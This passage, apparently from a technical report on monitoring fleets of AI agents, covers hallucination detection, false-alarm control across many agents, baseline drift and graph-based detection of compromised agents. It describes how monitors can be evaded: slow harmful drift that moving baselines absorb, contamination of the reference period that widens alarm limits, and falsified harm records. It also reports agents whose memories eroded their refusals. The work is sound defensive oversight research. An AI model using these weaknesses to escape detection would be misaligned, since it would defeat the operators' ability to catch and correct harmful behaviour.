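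The delays in the table leave out missed hallucinations, and the fastest detector also missed the most. Itkin therefore computed a second average that counts each miss as a delay equal to the number of tokens left in the text, which gave 56 to 66 tokens. The false-alarm budget was also loose. The texts averaged about 120 tokens, so a run length of 100 means more than one false alarm per clean text on average. A service that tolerated false alarms in only 1% of its clean texts would need a far higher threshold and would presumably catch even fewer hallucinations.

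Most of the improvement over logistic regression came from scoring each token better. Of the 19 tokens saved, Itkin attributes about 13 to a nonlinear score and 4.5 to CUSUM's accumulation of evidence. The remaining two came from the network's use of context and were within the margin of error.

He also traced the causes of the gap between the delays of 1.3 and 11.5 tokens. The network's score carried only 0.78 nats per token instead of 3.5, which would give a delay of 5.9 tokens if successive scores were independent. But the scores of neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. The standard correction for dependence predicts a delay of about 126 tokens, ten times too long, because it applies over many correlation periods and these detectors raised their alarms within one. Neither formula is reliable for such short delays, so an operator has to measure them.

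Rescaling the score did not change the evidence it carried, and adding features that compared the text with five regenerated versions did not shorten the delay. The raw features differed between faithful and hallucinated text more in their spread than in their averages, but an ordinary CUSUM mainly detects changes in an average. Itkin built a CUSUM on the change in spread, which caught 6.5 percentage points more onsets than the boosted trees at a similar delay, but only for texts from open-weight models.

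## How are false alarms kept manageable across many agents?

The methods in the previous section limit false alarms in one stream. An operator with 1,000 agents has at least 1,000 streams, and a false-alarm rate that is harmless for one agent can produce more alarms than anyone can read.

### Why most alarms are false when anomalies are rare

Suppose 1,000 agents each take 100 steps an hour, and one of those 100,000 steps is anomalous. A monitor scores every step, catching 90% of anomalous steps and raising a false alarm on 0.1% of normal ones. On average, it raises about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true alarms an hour, so its precision is about 0.9%. At three minutes per alarm, each hour of operation takes about five hours to review.

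| What changes | False alarms per hour | True alarms per hour | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Detection rises to 100% | 100 | 1 | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.01% | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.001% | 1 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Ten anomalous steps an hour | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 100 agents, still one anomalous step an hour | 10 | 0.9 | 8% |
| 100 agents, one anomalous step every ten hours | 10 | 0.09 | 0.9% |

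By Bayes' rule, the ratio of true to false alarms equals the ratio of anomalous to normal steps, multiplied by the detection rate and divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the result is (1/99,999) × (0.9/0.001), or about 0.009. Perfect detection would increase this ratio by only a ninth, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would increase it tenfold.

The operator lowers the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold, but the monitor then catches fewer anomalies. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for normal and anomalous steps, the monitor above scores anomalous steps about 4.4 standard deviations higher than normal ones on average. A threshold that only one normal step in a million exceeds would cut false alarms to one every ten hours and raise precision to 78%, but the detection rate would fall from 90% to 35%.

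### Three error measures

Let R be the number of alarms in some period and V the number of them that are false.

- The family-wise error rate is P(V ≥ 1), the probability of at least one false alarm.
- The false discovery rate is E[V/max(R, 1)], the expected share of alarms that are false. The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when there are no alarms.
- The expected number of false detections is E[V].

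In the example, the family-wise error rate over an hour is practically 100%, the false discovery rate is about 99%, and the expected number of false detections is 100. An operator whose system halts all agents at every alarm should limit the family-wise error rate. If people review the alarms one by one, the expected number of false detections determines their workload, and the false discovery rate shows how often a review is worthwhile.

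The usual corrections for multiple testing assume a fixed set of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each step's p-value is the probability that a normal step would score at least as high. If the agents take 100,000 steps an hour, keeping the family-wise error rate (the chance of at least one false alarm) to 5% over that hour means flagging only steps with a p-value of at most 0.05/100,000. Over a day the limit is 24 times lower, and over an endless stream it is zero.

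The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to limit the false discovery rate. It sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, where α is the target rate, and flags the steps with the k smallest p-values. The monitor would therefore have to wait for the batch to end. If only one step has a small p-value, that value must be at most α/m for the step to be flagged, which is as strict as the Bonferroni correction.

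Online versions of the procedure decide at every step whether to raise an alarm. They start with an allowance for error. Each test uses some of it, and each alarm restores some. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) shows that this works poorly when anomalies are rare. During a long quiet period, the significance thresholds shrink towards zero and the monitor stops detecting anything, a problem known as alpha-death. The opposite problem is piggybacking, in which a series of detections increases the allowance so much that the monitor then accepts weak evidence.

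*Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) addresses both problems by giving older alarms less weight. At step T, an alarm from step t counts as δ^(T−t), with δ slightly below 1. Rebjock and colleagues found that thresholds could still decay under this scheme, and adapted it so that the thresholds never fall below a positive minimum. If the target is 10%, δ is 0.99999, and 1 is added to the weighted number of alarms in the denominator, their condition permits a constant threshold of one in a million per step. This is the strict threshold from the example above. Because it stays constant, the monitor keeps working through quiet periods, but it is strict enough that the monitor still misses many weak anomalies.

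### Error over patience

The monitor can accumulate evidence over an agent's successive steps, as CUSUM does, but this creates a conflict between the error measures. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, consider an overseer who stops to write a report at the first alarm. If no agent has changed, everything in that report is false. Any monitor with a finite average run length eventually raises a false alarm, however long that takes, so its worst-case false discovery rate and family-wise error rate are both 100%.

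They therefore divide the error by the expected monitoring time. For a reporting time τ, the error over patience is the largest possible value of

(error at τ) / E[τ],

over all change points and all rules for choosing τ that have a finite expected duration. The error can be any of the three measures. If error over patience is at most α, a report after an expected B steps has an error of at most αB. An overseer who wants at most 5% error in any report within 2,400 steps can set α = 0.05/2,400, or 1/48,000, and still choose when to report after looking at the data.

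Dandapanthula and Ramdas give each of the K agents its own e-detector and offer two rules for deciding which agents to flag:

- e-d-Bonferroni flags every agent whose e-detector reaches K/α. It limits the expected number of false detections, and therefore also the family-wise error rate.
- e-d-BH sorts the e-detectors and finds the largest r for which the r-th highest is at least K/(αr). It flags the top r agents and limits the false discovery rate.

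The proof for e-d-BH starts with the r agents that the rule flags, each of which has an e-detector of at least K/(αr). Each agent flagged by mistake adds 1/r to the false share, and 1/r is at most α/K times that agent's e-detector. An unchanged agent's e-detector has an expected value of at most the expected number of steps, so summing over the unchanged agents gives an expected false share of at most α times the expected number of steps.

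With 1,000 agents and α = 1/48,000, e-d-BH flags a single agent only if its e-detector reaches 48 million. To flag ten agents together, each must reach 4.8 million, and to flag 100, each must reach 480,000. The delay grows slowly with the threshold because evidence multiplies from step to step. In the tool-error example from the previous section, where the error rate rises from 5% to 20%, an agent needs about 127 calls to reach 48 million. A monitor for a single agent with the same α would need about 77. Watching 1,000 agents instead of one therefore adds about 50 calls to the delay. If 100 agents change together, the delay falls to about 94 calls.

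Dandapanthula and Ramdas's simulations, with 100 streams, 400 steps and a 5% error limit, show how much the error rate can depend on when alarms are reported. When no stream changed, an older procedure that reapplies Benjamini–Hochberg at every step had a false discovery rate of about 5% at each of the fixed times they checked. But it produced a false report at some point in 91% of runs, compared with 2.7% for e-d-BH. When half the streams shifted by half a standard deviation, e-d-BH took an average of 77 steps to flag 80% of them, and e-d-Bonferroni took 112. Separate detectors with no correction for the number of streams took 68 steps, but they raised a false alarm in 97% of the runs without a change.

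The permitted error grows with monitoring time. In the 1,000-agent example, it reaches 100% at 48,000 steps, or 20 days at 100 steps an hour, after which there is no guarantee. The operator can restart the monitor every day, but this discards evidence that has built up slowly. Replacing the e-detectors with e-processes keeps the false discovery rate below a fixed level at any reporting time, but makes late changes slower to detect.

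The guarantee also covers only the agents flagged at the moment of the report. An agent can drop off the list when its evidence weakens, so a ticket queue that keeps every past alarm may contain a larger share of false ones. The guarantee also requires each agent's baseline to remain valid given the records of all the other agents. If the executor's next action can be predicted from the planner's trace, a baseline built from the executor's trace alone may not meet this condition.

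### A limit over a moving window

An overseer may find it more natural to ask for at most a 20% chance of a false alarm in the next two weeks. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, call this chance the sequential family-wise error rate. They use a statistic S, for which small values suggest a change, and look for a cutoff c such that, for any window of Δ tests, the probability that the smallest S is at or below c is at most α.

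The difficulty is that successive tests share data. In their set-up, the monitor tests once a day for a change in the previous seven days, so neighbouring tests overlap almost completely. They therefore find the cutoff by simulation:

1. Generate many data sets without a change, each long enough for a baseline period and one window.
2. Run the monitor on each and record the smallest S in the window.
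3. For a 20% limit, set c at the value that 20% of these minima fall below.

For a single series and a 14-day window, the simulated cutoff gave a false-alarm rate of 22% against a target of 20%. The Bonferroni correction gave 11% because it treats overlapping tests as if they were separate. Because of this extra caution, it detected a one-standard-deviation shift in the mean in 45% of cases, compared with 57% for the simulated cutoff.

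Martin and colleagues designed the method for smartphone data from psychiatric patients, with one series per person. If an operator applied a 20% false-alarm limit to each of 1,000 agents separately, about 200 agents would raise a false alarm in every window. The operator could extend the method by simulating all the agents together and recording the smallest S across agents as well as days. Replaying recorded normal runs would preserve the dependence between agents if the operator replayed runs from the same period together. The method needs a stable baseline and many simulations. For a 1% limit, 1,000 simulated windows leave only ten below the cutoff, which makes the estimate of c imprecise.

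### Maximum or sum

To decide whether any agent has changed, the monitor can use either the highest score or the sum of all the scores. The better choice depends on how many agents have changed. Suppose 1,000 agents have independent, normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the monitor is allowed a false alarm rate of 5%. The highest score then needs a threshold of about 3.9. The sum has a standard deviation of √1,000 ≈ 31.6, so its threshold is about 52.

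| Change | Detected by the maximum | Detected by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent's score rises by 5 | 87% | 7% |
| 100 agents' scores rise by 1 | 21% | 94% |

A rise of 5 in one agent's score is small compared with the noise in the sum of 1,000 agents' scores. That score would have to rise by about 93 for a test on the sum to detect the change 90% of the time. When 100 agents' scores each rise by 1, no single score stands out, but the sum rises by 100.

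An operator who does not know which kind of change to expect can run both tests and give each half the error budget. In this example, the single agent would still trigger an alarm about 83% of the time and the group of 100 about 89%, so running both reduces detection only slightly.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared using the largest CUSUM with using the sum of the CUSUMs on 50 simulated streams, with thresholds set for an average run length of about 1,000. When 5 streams shifted by 0.4 standard deviations, the largest CUSUM detected the change after 44 steps on average and the sum after 37. When 25 streams shifted, the largest CUSUM took 27 steps and the sum took 8. They did not test a change in a single stream, the case that most favours the largest CUSUM.

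Summing scores across agents does not show which agents changed, and positive and negative changes can cancel out. In one of Song's experiments, all 200 coordinates of a data set rose by the same small amount, and a test on their sum detected 443 of 500 changes. When half the coordinates fell instead, it detected 34. If some agents slow down and others speed up, the monitor should add squared scores or one-sided evidence, such as CUSUM values for each direction. Tests for an unknown subgroup of colluding agents (see the section on activations) lie between using the maximum score and summing all the scores.

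### Conformal p-values

The calculations above assume that the operator knows how scores are distributed in normal operation. The reconstruction error of an autoencoder or a suspicion score from a language model has no known distribution. Conformal p-values solve this by ranking a new score among the scores of runs known to be normal. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study the formula

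p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration runs, which the developer must keep separate from the runs used to train the detector. (They define low scores as suspicious, so the inequality in their version points the other way.) If 4 of 999 normal runs score at least as high as the new run, p = 5/1,000.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration runs and a new normal run could swap places without changing their joint distribution. The new run is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it raises a false alarm by getting a p-value of 0.005 or lower is at most 0.5%. This limit holds for any scoring model, though a poor model detects fewer anomalies.

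With n normal runs for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A Bonferroni limit of 5% across 1,000 agents requires a p-value of 0.00005 or lower for each alarm, so the operator needs at least 19,999 normal runs before any single agent can trigger one.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the operator has only one. With 999 calibration runs and an alarm at p ≤ 0.01, the actual false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, and it stays the same as long as the operator keeps that set. Bates and colleagues construct more conservative p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but these detect fewer anomalies. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) deals with limits on the actual proportion of alarms that are false, rather than on the average proportion.

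Because all new runs share one calibration set, their p-values are correlated. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as the main challenge for false-discovery control. Bates and colleagues prove that Benjamini–Hochberg still limits the average false discovery rate. Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, is less robust. With three times as many new runs as calibration runs, a nominal 5% test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time. The formula behind that figure gives about 12% with equal numbers and 6% with ten times as many calibration runs as new runs. An operator who adds up evidence across agents therefore needs a large calibration set or an adjusted threshold.

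Agent streams can break exchangeability because steps within a run depend on one another, tasks and roles differ, and a model update can make every calibration run obsolete. Song's simulations show how much dependence can raise the false alarm rate of a different test that also assumes exchangeability. The simulated sequences contained no real shift, but successive values had a correlation of 0.5. A test that shuffled individual values, designed for a 5% false alarm rate, raised false alarms in 488 of 1,000 sequences. Shuffling blocks of 20 values lowered the rate to 4.5%, but the test then detected a real shift only 22% of the time.

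For agents, calibrating on whole runs is safer than calibrating on single steps. The operator can record the highest step score in each normal run and raise an alarm as soon as a live step's score exceeds 99% of those maxima. The alarm can come mid-run, and about 1% of normal runs will raise a false one. Separate calibration sets for different roles and tasks make it more plausible that live runs are exchangeable with calibration runs, but each set is smaller.

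### When agents share a model

Agents that run on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes and react in the same way to an unusual input, so their false alarms come in bunches. Bunching does not change the expected number of false alarms. The 100 false alarms an hour in the first example could come steadily, or as 1,000 at once every ten hours. In the second case, the family-wise error rate for an hour is about 10%. An overseer who can group those alarms by time and model version then has one incident to investigate instead of 1,000.

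Sums are very sensitive to causes that affect many agents' scores at once. If every pair of the 1,000 agents' scores has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the sum rises from 31.6 to about 105. The threshold of 52 then produces false alarms 31% of the time instead of 5%. Raising the threshold to restore 5% cuts detection of the 100 changed agents from 94% to about 25%, barely better than the maximum. The operator has to measure this correlation, because even a value too small to notice between two agents is enough to make the sum unreliable.

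The rules for error over patience still work when agents are correlated at the same moment, provided each agent's baseline is valid given the past of all the agents. Dandapanthula and Ramdas ran e-d-BH on 100 unchanged streams with a correlation of 0.5, and after 200 steps it was flagging a stream in only 1 of 1,500 runs. Their streams were simulated noise, though, and a baseline for real agents is harder to get right.

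Subtracting the median score of all agents from each agent's score removes much of the shared variation, but it also hides any fault that affects most agents equally, such as a malicious instruction in a document they all read. The monitor should therefore track the median as a separate stream with its own baseline.

If the provider updates the model and all 1,000 agents start writing longer messages, the resulting alarms don't count as errors in the false discovery rate. A rate of 5% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of alarms point to something harmful.

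## What happens when normal behaviour keeps changing?

After a provider updates its model, the old baseline no longer describes the agents. Agents also change more gradually as they learn and pick up information from one another. A monitor that keeps its old baseline will raise alarms over legitimate changes. Re-estimating the baseline from recent behaviour avoids these alarms, but the monitor can then come to treat harmful behaviour as normal.

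### Why a baseline goes stale

Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 endpoints (web addresses at which providers offer a model) every hour for more than four months. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely first tokens. They found about 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at Fireworks and about 0.8 at Chutes, two of the ten providers. Some of these may be changes in hardware or serving software, which the method cannot distinguish from a new model.

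An agent with a memory can change even when its model stays the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent worked on software problems for three rounds and saved the strategies it drew from its attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests beforehand and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. The success rate of these requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, although nobody had tampered with the memory. In another experiment, a model that trained on tasks it had written itself gradually became less safe over 200 training steps. Operators therefore can't assume that a change is harmless just because it came from learning.

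Xie adds that retrieved documents, tools, users' feedback and refusal policies can all shift after deployment. There is little evidence on how quickly this happens. *Agent Drift* (2026) puts the median onset at 73 interactions, but the figure comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions.

### From answers to a single line

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, track a whole system by repeatedly asking every agent the same questions. For the toner system, these might include "Which supplier is cheapest?" and "What is the spending limit?" The method has four steps:

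1. Each agent answers each of M questions, usually several times. The monitor embeds the answers and averages the embeddings of repeated answers. The result for each agent at each time is a table X with one row per question.
2. The monitor computes the distance between every two tables, D = ‖X − X′‖/M, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The tables can belong to different agents or to the same agent at different times.
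3. Multidimensional scaling represents each agent at each time as a point in a space with few dimensions. It chooses the points so that the distances between them match D as closely as possible.
4. The monitor compares the agents' points at each time with their points at every other time. A second scaling turns these comparisons into one value φ(t) for each time t, so the system's history becomes a single line on a chart.

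The line shows how much the answers have changed, but not whether they have improved. It moves both when a different supplier becomes the cheapest and when the executor starts giving the spending limit as €500.

The first three steps come from *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2025), which tested them on 99 agents. Each agent answered as a member of the US Congress and could look up that member's tweets. At 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, each agent answered 100 questions each on public health, politics and sweets. The largest shifts in the public health answers clustered around the first two years of COVID-19 (rank correlation 0.51, p = 0.014). The answers about sweets showed no such pattern (rank correlation 0.01).

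The choice of questions therefore determines which changes the monitor can detect, and Bridgeford and Helm have no rule for when a set of questions is broad enough. Their test for individual agents also raised false alarms for 5–10% of unchanged agents in simulations, against a target of 5%. Asking so many questions also takes a lot of computation. With 25 answers to each question, one topic at one date required 247,500 answers and about three hours on a high-end graphics processor.

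### Fixed and moving limits

Helm and colleagues set the alarm threshold with a Shewhart chart. The monitor computes the mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂ of φ over a reference period and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside μ̂ ± kσ̂. The reference period is an initial stretch of the run for a fixed baseline and the last w readings for a moving baseline.

In one simulation, five agents that ran on GPT-4o mini shared 50 questions. The correct answers to 40 questions never changed, and each of the other ten had a 4% chance of changing at every step. Each agent started with some of the answers and learned others by asking its colleagues. Agents that did not replace old answers were soon right only about 20% of the time on the changing questions, while agents that favoured recent memories did much better. The system therefore had to keep changing to stay accurate.

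The line drifted below the lower limit when the limits were calculated from steps 100 to 300 and then kept fixed, so the chart raised repeated false alarms. The line stayed mostly within the limits when they were recalculated over a moving window of 200 steps.

Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving false answers. When it switched abruptly, the moving chart raised several alarms in a row, even at k = 3. When it switched gradually, the limits moved with the line and the chart raised few alarms. The other agents' accuracy dropped sharply after the abrupt switch and then partly recovered. After the gradual switch, it declined slowly but settled at a lower level than after the abrupt one.

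The estimates of how often the chart raises an alarm come from 100 replications of each of three conditions: no false answers, a fast change and a slow change. Because of the cost, a simple program replaced the language model. It returned a stored answer if it had one and "I don't know" otherwise, and it repeated false answers about as often as the real agents had. At limits of two, three and five standard deviations, the slow change caused fewer alarms than the fast one, and at five it was nearly indistinguishable from no change. The program behaved similarly to the real agents in a comparison run, but it cannot check whether an answer is plausible, so alarm rates for more capable agents may differ.

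In simulations with up to 100,000 such programs, false answers reached most of the agents in some settings without raising the alarm rate. In other settings, the alarm rate rose to between 1.4 and 1.8 times that of a clean system. Several of the remaining comparisons were based on four or fewer alarms.

### Why a moving baseline absorbs a lasting change

The chart scores each reading by its standardised distance from the baseline, (φ − μ̂)/σ̂. Suppose φ jumps by δ and stays there. Once the window contains only readings from after the jump, μ̂ has also risen by δ, which cancels the jump in φ, and σ̂ has returned to its old value. Helm and colleagues prove that from then on, the probability of an alarm is exactly the ordinary false-alarm rate, assuming that readings are independent and the jump changes only their average level.

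The alarms usually stop much earlier, because a window that mixes old and new readings has a larger standard deviation. In the following example, the window holds 200 readings, and φ jumps from an average of 10, with a standard deviation of 1, to an average of 14.

| Readings since the jump in the window | Window mean | Window standard deviation | Distance of a typical new reading, in standard deviations |
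|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 12.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

With limits at three standard deviations, a typical reading is back within them after about nine steps. Helm and colleagues' approximation would give 50 steps, because it treats the standard deviation as unchanged during the transition. Even a very large jump stops causing alarms after about 20 steps, because it increases the standard deviation in proportion to its size. The fault may still be there when the alarms stop, so the monitor should keep each alarm open until a person closes it.

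Replacing the Shewhart chart with CUSUM does not solve the problem if the baseline is still computed from a moving window. CUSUM accumulates evidence of a shift while the shifted data is entering the window and retains it afterwards, but it adds no more once that data fills the window. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM also accumulates legitimate drift and raises false alarms.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

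Helm and colleagues also prove that harmful change can be too slow for a moving baseline to detect reliably. The whole system's answers can shift while the probability of an alarm stays close to the false-alarm rate. The result applies only to shifts below a certain size and requires enough compromised agents. It also depends on assumptions about how strongly and regularly those agents affect the line, which Helm and colleagues do not derive from the behaviour of real agents.

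They describe the choice of baseline as a trade-off between learning and security. A monitor should detect harmful drift without raising more alarms when agents learn from a real change in their environment. They prove that moving limits can miss slow harmful drift and that fixed limits raise alarms over large legitimate changes. Fixed limits also miss harmful drift that stays within the limits or does not affect the answers to the chosen questions.

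Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can meet both requirements against every adversary. They also suggest that for any particular pattern of harmful drift, some monitor could detect it. They have proved neither claim.

The conjecture is plausible for a monitor that measures only how far the answers have moved, because a legitimate change and a harmful one can move them equally far. But a monitor given the €200 spending limit can check whether the executor still gives that figure. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to remain even for monitors with access to reasoning, tool calls or activations, though they call this an open question.

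### How well the assumptions hold

If readings were independent and normally distributed, a 200-step window with limits at three standard deviations would give a false alarm about once every 320 steps. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that readings were not independent in their simulations and would not be in practice. Their absorption argument does not require independence, because a constant added to every reading cancels out either way. The false-alarm rate is more sensitive to dependence between readings. If φ wanders like a random walk, a new reading is typically about 1.4 window standard deviations from the window mean instead of about 1, so false alarms become more frequent. An operator should measure the rate on recorded runs.

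**Embeddings fitted with later data.** The scaling in steps 3 and 4 uses all the readings at once, so the position of the line at step 400 depends partly on answers from later steps, which a live monitor would not have. A live monitor would have to either set the coordinates using a reference period and place new readings in them, or refit on recent windows and align each result with a fixed reference. Helm and colleagues discuss both options, but their charts come from the fit to all the readings, so the results do not show how well a live version would work.

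A fault or attack during the reference period becomes part of the baseline and can also widen the limits. Suppose 200 reference readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the upper limit is three standard deviations above the mean. If a temporary fault adds 10 to ten of the readings, the mean rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to about 2.4, which moves the upper limit from 3 to 7.7. A later fault that raises readings by 6 would then usually go unnoticed. Using the median and the median absolute deviation instead would put the upper limit at about 3.3, but these also become unreliable once about half the readings are contaminated. In Helm and colleagues' method, contaminated data can also distort the coordinates, which better limits would not correct.

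Bridgeford and Helm also assume that each answer is independent of earlier questions. This suited their congressional agents, which answered every question separately, but an agent that remembers the monitor's questions may answer differently because of them. Even a correct answer about the spending limit does not guarantee that the executor will respect the limit when it places an order.

### Keeping a reference that does not move

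One response is to run a chart with a fixed baseline beside one with a moving baseline. The moving chart detects abrupt changes, and the fixed chart measures how far the system's behaviour has moved since somebody last approved it. An alarm from the fixed chart often means only that the agents have learned something, so it should prompt a review rather than a shutdown. Helm and colleagues suggest a different pair, a Shewhart chart and a CUSUM that both use moving baselines. This pair may catch some drift that either chart alone would miss, but both baselines still come to treat a lasting change as normal.

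Questions with permanent answers are a better fixed reference, because legitimate learning should not change the answers. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, 40 of the 50 questions had permanent answers. The researchers did not test accuracy on these questions as an alarm, although accuracy did fall during the gradual change that the moving chart mostly missed. An operator could also repeat a fixed set of harmful requests, which would have revealed the drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues found. The operator has to keep the test items out of the agents' memory, or the agents may learn to pass the test without behaving better elsewhere.

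Another response is to have people approve each new baseline. Xie argues that after a change of regime, operators may need to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them, with human review as one possible response to an alarm. Reviewers should compare each proposed baseline with the first approved one as well as the one before it. If they compare it only with the one before, they can miss a series of small, acceptable changes that adds up to an unacceptable one, just as a moving window can. Neither Xie nor Helm and colleagues test how well people make this judgement.

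Knowing when the model itself changed helps reviewers. Chauvin and colleagues' check distinguished original models from slightly modified copies with an AUROC of 0.915. Running it hourly costs about $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, but it requires token probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs no access to the model's internals and reports a trial on 131 endpoints. A confirmed update may explain why behaviour changed, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

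Each new baseline also requires new data. With the conformal p-values from the previous section, an operator of 1,000 agents may have to collect thousands of normal runs after every approved change. If updates come too often to allow this, the operator has to accept a higher false-alarm rate or pool data from similar agents.

### How much harm can build up before an alarm

A monitor that counts harmful outcomes does not need to track every change in behaviour. Passing a test does not constrain what an adversary does afterwards, so *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) studies a monitor that keeps checking outcomes during deployment and can stop the system.

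The operator sets a reference rate p₀ for harmful outcomes and a maximum number of tasks H. After t tasks, K of them harmful, the monitor computes the likelihood ratio

(r/p₀)ᴷ × ((1 − r)/(1 − p₀))ᵗ⁻ᴷ

for H evenly spaced rates r above p₀, and takes the average. This average is an e-process. The monitor stops the agents permanently when it reaches 1/α, which has a probability of at most α if the chance of harm never exceeds p₀.

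Singh's new result limits the excess harm, K − p₀t, which is the number of harmful outcomes above what the reference rate allows. For H of at least 8, the excess when the deployment ends or the monitor stops it is at most

√(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

Before an alarm, the average of the H likelihood ratios is below 1/α, so each ratio is below H/α. If the observed rate of harm were far above p₀, the ratio for the nearest candidate rate r would exceed H/α. Pinsker's inequality converts the bound on the ratio into a limit on the excess. The term ε allows for the gaps between candidate rates, and the final 1 accounts for the harmful outcome that triggers the alarm.

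With p₀ = 22.5%, α = 5% and 100 tasks, the bound is about 21.6 excess events. Singh also computed the exact worst case, an expected excess of 13.7. For 10,000 tasks, the bound is about 257, so a hundredfold increase in tasks raises it only twelvefold. The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, including those in which harm increases slowly or an adversary can read the monitor's current score.

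Averaging over many rates is important because a monitor that tests only for one high rate can miss a moderate rate indefinitely, just as the CUSUM set for a 20% error rate did not respond to 10%. When Singh's comparison monitor tested only for a rate of 88%, the worst-case excess over 100 tasks was 35.2.

In a live test on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a simulated environment for tool-using agents, an adversary knew the monitor's rule and saw its score. Over 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, the monitor cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment. It stopped 45 of these deployments and raised no alarm in 48 deployments without attacks. Violations fell partly because the agents completed only 12.21 of the 24 tasks on average. Violations per completed task fell less, from about 0.50 to 0.31.

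The bound requires a trustworthy record of whether each task caused harm, which is often the hardest thing to get. If the agents can falsify that record, or harm appears only weeks later, the monitor's count is wrong. The bound also counts a minor violation and an irreversible one equally, and it does not limit harm within the reference rate, p₀. If the normal rate is 10% and p₀ is 22.5%, an adversary can cause 12.5 extra harmful outcomes per 100 tasks before any count as excess. The operator can lower p₀ to reduce this allowance, but if tasks later become harder and the normal rate rises above p₀, the false-alarm guarantee no longer holds.

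## How are anomalies found in the interactions between agents?

The monitors in the previous sections score each agent separately or track the whole system's answers to a fixed set of questions. In the toner run with last month's price, each agent behaved normally by its own baseline, but the planner's next message contradicted the researcher's report. Some detectors look for such contradictions in a communication graph, whose nodes are the agents and whose edges are the messages between them. Others learn the normal course of a run from logs or compare the run with the system's design.

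### From a run to a graph

Each edge points from a sender to a receiver. In the second half of the toner run, the researcher reports to the planner and the planner instructs the executor, so the graph has two edges.

The monitor then adds the agents' text to the graph. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each node an embedding of what the agent has written so far, and each edge an embedding of the messages sent along it. The text on the edges matters when an agent tells different things to different agents. G-Safeguard merges the embeddings of messages sent along the same edge without keeping their order, so it cannot tell whether a price reported in them rose or fell.

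A graph neural network then updates the nodes in layers. In each layer, it does the following for every agent:

1. It combines the vector of each agent that sent a message with the vector of the edge the message used.
2. It merges the results for all senders into one vector, for example by averaging them.
3. It combines that vector with the receiving agent's own.

Training determines how the network weights the numbers in each step. After one layer, an agent's vector reflects the agents that wrote to it, and after two layers it also reflects the agents that wrote to those agents.

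### One round with the planner, researcher and executor

This example uses one number per agent instead of several hundred and leaves out the edge text. The number is +1 if the agent's text gives a price to order at, and −1 if it reports that there is no price. In each layer, an agent's new value is the average of its own value and the mean value of its senders. An agent without a sender keeps its value. The run with last month's price then looks like this:

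| Agent | Own text | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Planner | +1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Executor | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |

In normal runs, all three values stay at +1 if there is a price and an order, and at −1 if there is neither. The planner's 0 is therefore unusual, although +1 and −1 are both common values for its text. The executor's value changes only in the second layer, when the researcher's report reaches it through the planner.

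A trained network can do better than averaging. For example, it could subtract the sender's value from the receiver's, so that any disagreement produces a large number. But this works only if the embeddings reflect the disagreement. A sentence giving last month's price can be almost identical to one giving today's, and then the graph adds little.

### Training on labelled attacks

G-Safeguard learns from runs in which every agent is labelled as attacked or normal. The network turns each agent's final vector into a probability p that the agent is under attack. Training minimises the cross-entropy, −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is 1 for an attacked agent and 0 for a normal one. An attacked agent adds about 0.1 to this loss if p = 0.9 and about 2.3 if p = 0.1.

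The detector runs at the end of each round of dialogue. If it flags an agent, the system removes that agent's outgoing edges for the next round, so the agent can receive messages but not send them. Because false claims spread, the detector has to find agents that others have misled as well as the original source, which means an alarm does not show where the attack began.

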